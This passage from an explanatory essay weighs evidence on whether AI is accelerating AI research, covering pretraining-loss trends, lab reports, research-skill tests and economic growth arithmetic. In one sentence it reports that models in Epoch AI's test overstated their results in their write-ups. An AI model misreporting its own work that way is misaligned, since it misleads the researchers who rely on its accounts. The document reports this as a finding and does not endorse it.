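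Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) take the pessimistic case further in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, better algorithms come from spending on computing, as in the funded laboratory, so the length of tasks AI can complete grows in proportion to the growth of computing power. If that growth slows as OpenAI's projections imply, models would complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. This result shows how far off an extrapolation could be if outside money has been driving the trend, but it is not evidence against a software explosion, which the model rules out by assumption.

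### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The companies' own records and tests of AI researchers provide more direct evidence. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published its history of pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. The evaluation group METR (November 2026) analysed that history in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Google DeepMind reported on its own progress in October, as Decrypt described in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, discussed the subject again in a November interview covered by The News International.

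Two studies tested models on research directly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) had models and 24 human experts choose experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks, with the same coding agent running all the experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent one that humans had developed and the models had not seen.

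| Evidence | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR on OpenAI's record | Fall in pretraining loss | About seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–25 |
| Google DeepMind, October | Internal index of ability | Steady rise, no significant speed-up |
| Google DeepMind's chief, November | Judgement in an interview | AI's help in building its successors is a major factor in recent gains |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Efficiency with experimental computing power | Claude Opus 5.5 at 2.3 times the best human attempts |
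| Epoch AI | Share of the human method's gain | 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2% for Claude Fable 5 |

OpenAI's record is the clearest sign that something has changed, since standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. But like any trend, it doesn't show the cause, and larger training runs, better data or a good human idea could all lower the loss. OpenAI wrote that AI could bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests that it expects most of AI's contribution to come later. The loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, where Kaplan notes that models learn to solve science problems and write code.

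Google DeepMind's October report is the best evidence that automating code differs from automating research. AI wrote most of the company's production code, yet about 88 per cent of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. The October report deserves more weight than Kavukcuoglu's later remark because it included measurements, though the remark may reflect newer results.

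Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that if researchers spend half their time on necessary work other than coding, even instant coding can at most double their output. This resembles Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

The two tests of AI researchers seem to conflict because they measure different skills. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, models chose experiments within a set task. Skill at this can partly replace chips, because a better researcher needs fewer experiments. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. In Epoch AI's test, models had to find a new method. They failed after thousands of dollars of experiments, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the human method. AI that is excellent at choosing experiments but poor at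 finding new methods could speed up progress for a time without making it self-sustaining.

Researchers' own estimates are less reliable than either test. Anthropic's heaviest AI users reported that AI made them a median of twice as productive, but wunan doubts these figures in a forum post because people tend to overestimate this effect. In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) likewise concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and question framing.

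METR later examined Anthropic from the inside. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, summarises the result as a doubling of the company's pace. However, METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much of any speed-up came from AI and how much from Anthropic's spending on computing, which was growing fourfold each year.

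The amount of AI work going into research is rising. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values researchers' use of agents at the prices customers would pay. At that rate, use would grow 4,000-fold in a year, which the supply of chips could not support for long. This valuation also doesn't measure how much useful research the agents help produce.

AI capability scores have also risen faster since late 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's combined index, above this faster trend, but call it "just one data point" on whether AI is speeding up AI research. The faster trend began when companies added reasoning to their models, long before agents could do much research, so this human invention is a better explanation than AI speeding up research. AI probably contributes to current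 progress, but none of this evidence shows that progress would continue at its present pace if spending stopped growing.

### A fast sector in a slow economy

Despite this rapid growth, data centres have raised total output by well under 1 per cent. The effect of AI's growth on total output depends on AI's share of output and its price. Suppose that AI services make up 0.1 per cent of an economy and triple every year, while everything else grows by 2 per cent. If the price of AI services stays the same, total growth changes as follows.

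| Year | AI's share of output at the start | Total growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 7.0% | 16% |
| 6 | 18% | 38% |

If AI services start at 0.1 per cent of total output and triple each year at a constant price, they barely affect total growth for two years, but growth is explosive by the sixth. If the price instead falls by two thirds each year, customers spend the same amount on three times as many services, so AI's share stays near 0.1 per cent and total growth stays barely above 2 per cent however long the tripling continues. Computers have followed the second pattern more closely, since their share of American business income is lower now than in the late 1990s. Rapid growth in AI's abilities or in the number of chips therefore has little effect on total output unless people also spend a growing share of their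 income on what AI produces.

The same arithmetic limits outside funding. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI is close to $1 trillion a year. If it doubled every year, it would equal today's entire US output in about five years. Well before then, either the economy would have to grow much faster or investment would have to slow. If investment slows and software keeps improving at the same rate, the industry will look much more like the self-improving laboratory than the funded one.
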